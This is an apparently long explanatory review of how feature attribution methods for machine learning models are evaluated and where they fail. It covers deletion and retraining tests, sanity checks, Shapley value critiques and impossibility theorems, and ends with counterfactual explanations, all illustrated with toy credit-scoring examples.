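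The main objection is that deletion creates inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. A classifier may mislabel a photograph with grey patches whether or not the patches cover anything important. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect using a ResNet-50 network that correctly classified 76.68% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network's accuracy fell mainly because the images looked unfamiliar.

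They also made an artificial dataset with 16 features, only 4 of which were informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Deleting features in that order still lowered accuracy quickly, so a deletion test would have scored this ranking highly.

Credit data have the same problem. If we set an applicant's income to zero but keep her large mortgage, the training data may include no one like her. Shapley values that fill in removed features independently of the rest also depend on the model's output for such applicants. A deletion test can therefore agree with the attribution it is supposed to check because both share the same error.

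### Retraining the model without them

Hooker and colleagues proposed to solve this with a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). For each attribution method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained networks from scratch on the modified images. If the attribution method had found the important pixels, these networks should do badly. They tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three image collections and trained five networks for each modified dataset. For comparison, they also ranked pixels at random and with an edge-detection filter.

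The standard methods of gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network) did no better than random pixels, and usually did worse. SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions for 15 noisy copies of an image, didn't help either. But two variants of it did far better than random. One squares the attributions before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance.

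Squaring the attributions, without any noisy copies, raised the standard methods slightly above random. Squaring removes the sign, so a pixel with a strongly negative attribution moves from the bottom of the ranking to near the top. Part of the poor result may therefore come from how the test turned signed numbers into a ranking.

A more basic objection is that ROAR tests a retrained model, not the one we wanted to explain. If the toy lender deletes income from its records and fits a new formula, that formula can use the salary account instead and score everybody exactly as before. ROAR would then make income look unimportant, although the original formula relied on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a piece of information is gone, and they recommend deleting features at several levels to catch this. They argue that if accuracy does fall,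 the deleted features were very likely informative to the original model too. Still, the test seems to measure the information in the data at least as much as the original model's use of it.

Later work found that the shape of the deleted area matters too. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported that its own method scored slightly below two others on ROAR, and that smoothing its maps was enough to close the gap. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026), Song, Cha and Seo studied this effect directly. They deleted half of each photograph in a collection of bird images, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. The retrained networks scored 71% with scattered pixels and 28% with rectangles. ROAR would therefore rate the random rectangle as a much better explanation, even though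 neither choice uses any information about a model.

Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of real attribution methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, but it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the average score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later variant designed to fix some of ROAR's flaws. Many of the differences were small, and the results for one popular method, Grad-CAM, were inconclusive. They also constructed a case with two features in which processing removes all the attribution's information about the model but still improves the score.

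This changes how we should read the 2018 results. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that the two successful methods tended to delete whole objects, while the others deleted pixels spread over the image. The two methods may therefore have done well partly because they deleted compact shapes. The same bias is harder to use as an explanation for the standard methods' failure, because random pixels are about as scattered as pixels can be and should have been affected too.

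### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a much less demanding requirement, that an explanation of a model should change when the model does. If we replaced the toy lender's point values with random numbers and an applicant's attributions stayed the same, those attributions could not have shown how the lender made its decision.

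"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. In the first, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network has learned nothing about what the images show, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

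Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when all the model's weights were random. These maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. An edge map of a bird looks like a sensible explanation of the label "bird", so people who judged the maps by eye could easily have approved of them.

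After Adebayo and colleagues scrambled several layers of the model, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of the bird, because the method multiplies the sensitivity by the input, and the input contains the bird. But the signs of the attributions changed so much that their rank correlation with the original fell to zero almost at once. Someone who looked only at where the map was bright would probably have missed this change.

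Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images may have caused the failures. A standard picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network may respond to it, as a trained network should. Similar maps from the two networks therefore don't show that the method ignores the model.

To separate the two, they designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. The maps for networks that had not learned the task highlighted both halves, while those for the trained network highlighted only the espresso. Plain gradients showed this pattern, and so did guided backpropagation, which had failed the original check.

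Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model. They object that the check is too weak a basis for choosing between methods, since both pass on a suitable task. That seems right, but it doesn't help much if someone wants to use guided backpropagation on ordinary photographs, where the map still looks the same for a trained network and a random one.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the version of the check that starts scrambling at the output. When only the upper layers are random, the lower ones still respond to the same shapes, so we shouldn't expect even a good map to change completely. A method that gave every pixel a random score would also pass, because it would produce a new map each time. The check can expose a method that ignores the model, but passing it is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

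### Planting the answer

A more direct approach is to set up a case where we know what the model used. Suppose we add a meaningless code to a lender's past records, X for everyone who repaid and Y for everyone who defaulted, and shuffle all the other columns so that they predict nothing. A model that does well on these records must be using the code, so a faithful attribution must rank the code first. Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs work on the same principle.

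Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a set of images and models for which the relative importance of features was known in advance. Some widely used methods were more prone than others to false positives, giving too much importance to features that mattered little to the model. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, developed a way to modify existing datasets so that the correct attribution is known. They tested saliency maps, attention weights and rationales (passages that a model selects as the grounds for its output) and found several deficiencies. They recommend that new methods pass this kind of test before being deployed.

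These studies test whether an attribution finds a feature that the researchers already know about, but a developer looking for faults doesn't know which feature to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models that verifiably relied on a planted artefact, then tested whether explanations would reveal it to a user who didn't know what to look for. They tested feature attributions and two other kinds of explanation, one based on human concepts and one that ranks the training examples. None was effective, especially when the artefact was hard to notice, such as a blurred background. Attributions also pointed to artefacts in models that did not rely on them.

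This is consistent with Ribeiro and colleagues' success with LIME, because the classifier there relied on the word "Posting", and anyone who sees that word at the top of a list can tell that it has nothing to do with religion. A blur has no name or clear location, so even a heat map that perfectly reflects the model's reliance on it may mean nothing to the person looking at it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at this, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on the task. The negative result therefore probably shouldn't be extended to all methods, but it does count against treating a clean-looking attribution as evidence that a model has no hidden faults. A model's owner can also deliberately make its attributions look harmless.

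Planted tests are limited because the planted reason tends to be simple. A method could reliably find one strong artificial signal and still misdescribe a credit model that combines many weak ones.

### Heat maps and radiologists

Medicine seems to offer another source of correct answers, since a radiologist can mark where the disease is. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared the heat maps of seven methods with areas that radiologists had outlined. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven located the disease less accurately than a human benchmark. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

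This is a serious defect for a doctor who wants to see where the disease is, whatever its cause, but it doesn't show that the maps are unfaithful. Suppose a model has learned to recognise collapsed lungs by the tubes that doctors insert to treat them. A faithful map would highlight the tube and miss the lung, and the comparison would count this as the map's error when it is the model's. An unfaithful method that always highlighted the lungs would score better. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located disease better when the model was more confident, as we would expect if the model were partly responsible for the errors. Grad-CAM can also cause errors itself, because it computes its map from a late layer of the network, where the image has been reduced to a coarse grid.

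In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) measured the faithfulness of Grad-CAM maps separately from their agreement with outlines that people had drawn around the objects. They trained some networks in the usual way and others of the same kinds to place images of the same class close together. Maps for the second group tended to be more faithful, but the results on agreement with the outlines were inconclusive. The explanation method was the same throughout, so we can't use a faithfulness score from one model to predict how the same method will do on another.

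### When methods disagree about one decision

Someone without access to these tests could run several methods and see whether they agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed data scientists and compared six popular methods on several datasets and models. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most for a prediction, how those features ranked, and whether each raised or lowered it. The data scientists had no principled way to settle these disagreements and tended to use rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

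Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may be comparing the applicant with different baselines. They can also make the same mistake if both rely on the same impossible applicants, so agreement doesn't prove that their scores are faithful to the model. The main difficulty is that a person who receives only one of the lists can't know what the others would have contained.

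In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on the kind of data that lenders use. They trained three models on each of 32 datasets: a logistic regression, which is a simple weighted sum, and two kinds of tree ensemble. They then explained a sample of decisions with LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which sets one feature at a time to its average and records how much the output changes.

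They sorted the models into bands by how well they predicted. The largest band contained models with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases) between 70 and 75%. For cases that all three models got right, the averages in that band were:

| Measure | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (−1 to 1, higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
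| Selectivity (0 to 1, lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is more stable) | 0.17 | 1.11 | 0.13 |

The faithfulness estimate measures how well the attributions match the changes in output when features are altered. Selectivity is measured by deleting features in order of importance, as in the deletion tests above. Both are established measures of faithfulness, yet one shows a very large gap between the methods and the other almost none. Average sensitivity instead measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes very slightly. LIME does well on it despite its low faithfulness estimate, so a stable explanation can still describe the model poorly.

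Pereira and colleagues suspect that feature ablation does so well on the faithfulness estimate because the method and the measure use similar logic. They suggest selectivity as a fairer comparison. Their settings may also have hurt the other two methods. They ran both with only 200 altered copies per case, although the datasets averaged 93 features and the largest had 1,776. Two hundred copies are too few to estimate 1,776 weights reliably, so some of the poor scores may reflect rough estimates rather than the methods themselves. They also used a very narrow neighbourhood for LIME, and note that LIME is sensitive to this choice.

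Pereira and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a model's accuracy and how faithful its explanations were, and on some measures more accurate models had less faithful explanations. They think the complexity of the data matters more. Faithfulness did tend to be lower for cases that all the models got wrong, especially with LIME, and these are the cases that a developer, or an applicant with a grievance, has the most reason to want explained.

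### When accepted tests disagree

The toy lender shows how a test can favour the method it resembles. The applicant with all three features has a score of 900. Feature ablation, with 0 as the replacement value, assigns 400 points to her income, 300 to her low debt and 100 to her long history. Shapley values, compared with an applicant who has none of the features, assign 300, 200 and 100. We can test both lists by adding up the points for some of the features and comparing the total with the drop in her score when we delete those features.

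| Features deleted | Actual drop | Drop predicted by ablation | Drop predicted by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 400 | 400 | 300 |
| Low debt | 300 | 300 | 200 |
| Income and low debt | 500 | 700 | 500 |
| All three | 600 | 800 | 600 |

Results on the *infidelity* test depend on which features it deletes. Ablation gets a perfect score when the test deletes one feature at a time, while Shapley values are wrong about income and debt. If the test instead deletes income and debt together, Shapley values get the perfect score, because ablation counts the extra points twice.

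Shanklin and colleagues prove that the conflict also arises between different tests. They build a model with four yes/no features that outputs 20 for the case being explained, and compare three attributions that each rank a different pair of features highest. To measure infidelity, they delete one feature at a time and average the squared errors.

| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
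|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does best on a different test. Deleting features 3 and 4 reduces the output from 20 to 1, so that pair has the highest comprehensiveness. But keeping only 3 and 4 leaves an output of 6, while keeping only 2 and 3 leaves 7, so 2 and 3 are slightly better on sufficiency. The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of deleting any one feature, but comes last on both of the other tests. The tests disagree even though switching a feature on never lowers this model's output.

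Shanklin and colleagues think the tests conflict because they check different things, rather than because some are bad. They reconstruct eight published tests in a common form and find that some check whether the attributions predict changes in the output, others whether the output depends on the top features, and others whether the top features are enough to support it. So a better measuring procedure would not resolve the conflict, and evaluators have to justify their choice of test by how people will use the explanation.

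Their analysis covers only tests that leave the model unchanged, so it doesn't apply to ROAR. It also doesn't justify a test with a technical fault. If deletion creates inputs that the model handles arbitrarily, the result is unreliable whatever the purpose of the explanation.

In an example from their paper, a borrower's short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise her risk score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Past late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit enquiries by 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the two interacting features, giving each 2, so a notice limited to two reasons would list the late payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting features alone would lower her score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, the notice would not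 prompt her to check it.

For a borrower who wants to find errors in her file, testing the reasons by changing one entry at a time seems more useful. But this test can also miss features that affected the decision, as Shanklin and colleagues describe. Suppose the lender applies a penalty if *either* of two features is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the test gives neither feature any importance, and a lender that relied only on this test could leave both out of the notice.

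## What has been proved about the limits of feature attribution?

Two hypothetical lenders score applicants on income alone. One is an ordinary bank, and the other is a charity that prefers to lend to people on low incomes. Both approve applicants who score 600 or more, and the five incomes in the table are equally common among each lender's applicants.

| Income | Bank's score | Charity's score |
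|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 300 | 900 |
| $20,000 | 350 | 800 |
| $30,000 | 400 | 400 |
| $40,000 | 800 | 350 |
| $50,000 | 900 | 300 |
| Average | 550 | 550 |

An applicant who earns $30,000 scores 400 with either lender, 150 points below the average. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to that difference, and income is the only feature, so its attribution is −150 for both lenders. But earning $10,000 more would get her a loan from the bank and lower her score at the charity, so she can't tell from the attribution whether a higher income would help.

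Now suppose the bank cuts the score of people who earn $50,000 from 900 to 150. The average falls to 400, and the attribution for her income becomes zero. The scores at her own income and just above it haven't changed, so $10,000 more would still get her the loan. Her income still affects the decision even though its attribution is zero.

Completeness itself causes the problem here. Rough estimates and impossible applicants can't be the cause, because the values are exact and every applicant in the table is real.

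### A theorem about guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the same thing can happen with any number of features. The journal PNAS published the work in 2024. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The attribution method is complete.
- The method is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.
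- The model comes from a rich class. Whatever a model does near the applicant, the class must include others that do the same there and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.
- The baseline includes cases outside that neighbourhood. If the baseline is the training data, a single example is enough.

Integrated gradients and SHAP with independent filling are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional filling but have not proved it.

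The proof generalises our example of the people who earn $50,000. We fix the model's behaviour near the applicant and tilt the straight lines further from her, which changes the average score. Since the attribution is her score minus that average, a suitable tilt can produce any attribution. With several features, we add up one such function for each, and linearity lets us treat them separately.

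Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on hypothesis tests. Suppose a user sees only the attributions and has to decide whether the score rises or falls with income near the applicant. If she ignores the attributions and randomly answers "falls" 30% of the time and "rises" otherwise, she is correct for 70% of the models where the score rises and 30% of those where it falls, a total of 100%. According to the theorem, no rule based on the attributions, even a randomized one, can guarantee a total above 100% (specificity is at most one minus sensitivity), which is the sense in which she can do no better than random guessing.

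Both guaranteed success rates refer to the worst model of each kind, so a user who knows nothing else about her model can't rule out that it is one of the bad cases. The theorem doesn't imply that attributions mislead people half the time in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues also studied an average case using the functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. They compared the sign of the attribution with the sign of the slope at x = 1. If the baseline meets a mild condition, the signs differ more than a quarter of the time but less than half. The attribution's sign therefore gives some information about these functions, but not enough to rely on for one applicant.

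People draw conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who studied the eligibility rules of cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on a measure of patient survival. The bank example shows why a value close to zero doesn't imply that there is no effect.

Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They reliably show whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in one feature, which SHAP and integrated gradients can't guarantee. But gradients may give no information about a larger change. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* describes eight methods, including gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP, as local approximations that differ only in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the paper also proves that methods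 of this kind always have some neighbourhood in which the attribution doesn't match the model.

### How the methods did on trained networks

A theorem about the worst case might not matter if trained models avoid that case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data (one on credit approval) and three of images. For 20 test cases from each dataset, they used attributions to judge whether slightly raising or slightly lowering a feature would give the higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by changing the feature and running the network again.

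SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

The result for the first question is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test treated a high attribution as a reason to raise the feature. The sign of a SHAP value also depends on whether the applicant's value for the feature is above or below the average. For example, the toy applicant's missing income has a negative attribution, although having an income would raise her score. If about as many people are above the average as below it, SHAP would do no better than chance on this test, even for a linear model. A user who took into account which side of the average the applicant was on would do better.

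This may also explain why integrated gradients generally did worse when the baseline was the average than when it was the lowest value of every feature. Every case lies above the lowest values, so the sign of the attribution is more likely to match the slope with that baseline. This objection does not apply to the theorem itself, because the theorem covers every possible way of interpreting the numbers.

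### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model to find out. For the applicant who earns $30,000, running either lender's model once more with an income of $40,000 shows whether the higher income would change the result.

They also prove how many runs such a test needs if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose we want to test whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, and the output never changes faster than the input. We try n random values within the range and look for a change that large. The test never reports an effect that doesn't exist, and it finds a real one with probability 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ, where ε is the size of the effect, δ is the width of the range, and L is the limit on how fast the output can change. With these numbers, five runs give a 92% chance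 of finding an effect of one feature. Testing ten features that may act together takes about 20,000 runs, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

A lender can run a credit model 20,000 times, but an applicant usually can't run it at all. Someone using the method also has to decide which features to change together and by how much.

### Features that had no say in the decision

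Another criticism starts from logic. A set of facts in an application may be enough to determine the decision, whatever else the application contains. Such a set is minimal if removing any one fact means it is no longer enough. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

For the toy applicant with 400 points, the missing income is enough on its own for a refusal. Her low debt and short credit history are not enough, even together, because an applicant with both and an income would score 800. So only income is relevant, yet the other two features also got a share when we computed Shapley values for her refusal.

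For a worse case, suppose another lender gives all first-time borrowers a score of 500, because it has no records on them, and scores returning borrowers by their debt. The four kinds of applicant are equally common, and the threshold is still 600.

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| First-time borrower | 500 | 500 |
| Returning borrower | 600 | 200 |

A first-time borrower with low debt scores 500, and the lender refuses her. Every first-time borrower gets 500, so her debt made no difference. If we first learn that she is a first-time borrower, the expected score rises from 450 to 500, and learning her debt then changes nothing. If we first learn that her debt is low, the expected score rises from 450 to 550, and learning that she is a first-time borrower then lowers it by 50. Averaging over both orders gives all 50 points of credit to her low debt, which had no effect on her score,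 and none to her being a first-time borrower, which determined it.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that this combination can occur, along with three related failures. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes/no features, there are models in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. These proofs use exact Shapley values, so more accurate estimates would not help.

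The zero seems to be the more serious of the two failures. Low debt does make approval more likely for applicants in general, so a small positive value is a fair answer to how she compares with the average. But if the lender wrote its refusal notice from these values, the notice would leave out the feature given zero, which was the only one that mattered.

### Changing the payoff

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), two of whom were among the critics, later argued in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* that the failures come from SHAP's payoff, the expected output, and not from Shapley's formula. They proposed alternative payoffs that avoid all the failures known at the time.

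If we explain the refusal instead of the score, as we did for the toy applicant, the attributions for the first-time borrower already improve. Being new gets −0.375 and low debt gets +0.125, so the ranking is now right, but debt still gets a nonzero attribution.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) goes further and uses a payoff inspired by voting theory, in which a coalition either has enough votes to win or does not. In the simplest version, a set of features is worth 1 if it fixes the decision and 0 if it doesn't. Being new then gets 1 and debt gets 0. For a toy applicant with no income, high debt and a short history, the missing income is enough for a refusal, and so are the other two features together. Her missing income gets two thirds of the credit, and her debt and short history get a sixth each.

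These numbers measure something narrower than ordinary Shapley values do. They are never negative, so they cannot show that a feature counted in the applicant's favour, as the toy applicant's low debt did when it earned her 100 points. Checking whether a set of features is enough also requires considering every possible value of the others, which can take a lot of computation in a large model. Kumar and colleagues warned in 2020 that repairs to Shapley-based explanations would make them more complicated. This repair does, but it also shows that the proofs count against only one way of using Shapley values.

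### Advice that can't change smoothly

People often want an explanation to be robust, meaning that two nearly identical applicants get nearly identical explanations. They may also want it to guide recourse by showing applicants which way to change their features to get a different decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved that no attribution method can always do both.

For example, a lender might offer a subsidised loan to people who earn up to $20,000 and an ordinary loan to those who earn at least $40,000, and refuse everyone in between. The smallest change in income that would get a loan is a decrease for someone who earns $29,000 and an increase for someone who earns $31,000, so the attribution should point down for the first person and up for the second. An attribution that jumps between the two isn't robust, and one that changes smoothly must pass through zero, so it gives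 no direction to a person at some income near $30,000.

Bilodeau and colleagues note that this failure occurs near points where the best direction changes, whereas their own theorem applies to any applicant. A lender whose score depends only on income and always rises with it has no such points. The lender in the example could also tell applicants about both loans, which would be useful advice even though it isn't a single attribution.

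### What one explanation reveals about the model

An explanation can be faithful and still tell us nothing new, as when an applicant who already knows her score is told, "We refused you because your score was 400." In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask when an explanation adds information.

The definition starts with all the models the lender might be using that give the applicant her actual score, then keeps only those that would also give her the same explanation. The explanation is *informative* if the second set is less complex than the first. Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a set can fit random labels, so ruling out a few odd models is not enough.

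By this standard, SHAP values are not informative if the lender may be using decision trees of any depth. They depend only on the model's average output and its output for cases that share at least one feature value with the applicant. If features such as income can take any value, other people will almost never share any of her exact values. A deep enough tree can then give any scores to any finite list of other people and still produce the same SHAP values for her.

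SHAP values become informative if we know a limit on the tree's depth. This may be less reassuring than it sounds, because any reduction in complexity counts, however small. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for gradients. They also apply the definition to counterfactual explanations, which describe a changed case that would have got a different decision. An arbitrary counterfactual is informative only if the model is known to be simple. The nearest counterfactual is informative even for complex models, because it guarantees that everyone closer to the applicant gets the same decision as she did, but practical software rarely guarantees that it has found the nearest one.

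Günther and colleagues discuss the objection that a local explanation only has to describe one decision. They reply that all practical methods probe the model at other inputs to produce the explanation, so the explanation should be informative about how the model treats those inputs too. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since a refused applicant isn't trying to reconstruct the lender's model. Their result matters more to a regulator who hopes to learn how the lender treats people in general. Günther and colleagues point out that collecting more explanations doesn't help if each one is uninformative in their sense.

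An outside auditor could at least check whether the explanations contradict one another. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove bounds on how many decisions and explanations an auditor, or a group of users pooling what they receive, would need for this check. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers instead disclose more, such as how simple the model is or how large a region around the applicant's data the explanation covers.

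### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, an unreviewed preprint, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) make a different claim, about rankings of features across a whole model. They argue that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable when the developer retrains it, and complete all at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that attributions add up.

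Suppose income and the debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information. Depending on the random seed used in training, a model may rely mostly on one or the other. When that happens, a feature ranking can't stay the same across seeds without being wrong about some of the models. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They suggest averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting a tie when two features are too close to separate.

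The central argument is a few lines long and seems sound, but it assumes that retraining can reverse the order. How often this happens is an empirical question. The preprint reports 305 computer-checked theorems. The check shows that the theorems follow from the preprint's axioms, but not that the axioms describe real training. The preprint also wrongly states that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity incompatible, even though SHAP has both.

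The proposed average over 25 models may not explain why an applicant was refused, because the lender used only one model to decide her case. If another random seed would have produced a different reason, the lender's choice of model was partly arbitrary, but the reason it gave could still be faithful to that model.

### Where attributions remain useful

The limits these theorems set need not apply when we know more about the model. The clearest example is a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. Learning a feature's value then changes the expected score by the same amount whatever order the features are learned in, so there are no shared points to divide. If the toy lender dropped its 200 extra points, our applicant's Shapley values would be −100 for income, +50 for debt and −50 for credit history. Each is the number of points she gets for that feature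 minus the average number. Günther and colleagues credit the general result, that Shapley values with independent filling recover the parts of an additive model, to Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), both members of their group.

This is consistent with the theorem about guessing. The bank and the charity also have additive models, with one curve each, and the applicant is in fact 150 below the average of either curve. But the value −150 doesn't show which way the curve goes from there. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are uninformative even for additive models if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged. A lender with an additive model should therefore show people the curves. A developer who has only the SHAP values can plot them against income for many applicants to trace the income curve up to a constant.

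Knowing the direction of a curve helps too. Suppose a lender guarantees that its model is additive and that a higher income never lowers the score. A negative attribution for income then means that some higher income would earn more points, which rules out the charity. The attribution still doesn't show that the extra points would be enough for a loan.

With other models, attributions can account for the difference between a score and a stated baseline, but they should not be read as predictions of what changing a feature would do. They can also help a developer decide which features to test first. The example of the first-time borrower shows that such a shortlist can miss the feature that mattered, so a lender that has to give reasons should also change the features not on the list and rerun the model.

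## Is it better to say what would have changed the decision?

A lender can also explain a refusal by changing entries in the application and rerunning the model to find a change that would have led to approval. It then tells the applicant what that change is. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, call this a counterfactual explanation. They give the example of someone whose income of £30,000 was too low for a loan and who would have got it with £45,000. They wrote with European data protection law in mind, and the EU's Court of Justice has since mentioned this kind of statement in a ruling on automated credit assessment.

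A counterfactual explanation for the toy applicant with 400 points would be, "With a regular income, you would have got the loan." It requires no baseline and no choice about how to divide the 200 extra points. According to *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023), a counterfactual explains a decision, while feature importance explains a score.

### Finding the nearest approval

Usually many changes would reverse a refusal. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest one by solving

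arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's data, x′ is a changed version of it, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the output we want. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises distance from x. In practice, we start with a small λ, solve for x′, and raise λ until the output is close enough to the target.

For the distance, they suggest

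d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance between people's values in the data and the median value. Without this scaling, a one-dollar difference in income would count as much as a one-year difference in employment. Adding up absolute rather than squared differences favours solutions that change only a few features, and these are easier to read.

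The counterfactual can depend heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. With a plain squared distance, one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3 would have needed an impossible grade average of 8.4 to get an average prediction. With the scaled distance, the counterfactual left his grade average unchanged and raised his exam score to 34.9.

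For the toy lender, we can check every possible change. Half of the applicants have each feature, so every MAD is one half and every change adds 2 to the distance. For the applicant with 400 points, the only single change that works is a regular income, which gives 800.

If we set the target at 600 points, the formula also penalises scores above 600. Only applicants with an income, a long history and high debt score exactly 600, so with a large λ the formula would select a change in which she gains the first two but also takes on high debt. This is rarely a problem when the output changes smoothly, because some case near the threshold will hit the target. For the toy lender, we can avoid it by coding approval as 1 and refusal as 0 and aiming for 1. Yes/no features can also cause problems for the distance. If 70% of applicants had a short history, that feature's MAD would be zero and we would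 have to divide by it.

The applicant does not need to see inside the model to understand a counterfactual, because it describes how the decision depends on facts about her, not how the model computes it. The lender can find a counterfactual by running the model on changed applications. Wachter and colleagues used a gradient-based optimiser, which is faster for a neural network but requires more access to it.

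### When several changes would work

Another toy applicant has a regular income and nothing else, and scores 500. Low debt would raise her score to 800, and a long credit history would raise it to 600. Both are single changes at the same distance, so the lender can choose which to name. If she can repay her debts within a few months but is told only about her credit history, she could wait years longer than necessary.

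*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods produce sufficient ones. Low debt is sufficient to change the decision for this applicant, but it isn't necessary, and she can't learn that from a notice that mentions only debt.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that enough counterfactuals would reveal the model, which many lenders want to keep secret. If the lender discloses only some of them, it gains a new kind of power over the applicant. For example, it could describe the change that would qualify her for the loan that earns the lender the most interest.

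A feature that the counterfactual leaves out may still have affected the decision. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for two Black students changed their race as well as their exam scores, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for three white students, scored by the same network, did not change race. Wachter and colleagues warn that the absence of a protected characteristic from a counterfactual is not evidence that it was irrelevant.

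### From an explanation to advice

Telling a student that she would have received a more favorable prediction if she were white gives her grounds for a complaint but doesn't tell her what she could change. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, therefore distinguish explanations for contesting a decision from recourse, which advises people on what to do. Both must be true to the model, but recourse must also be true to how the world works.

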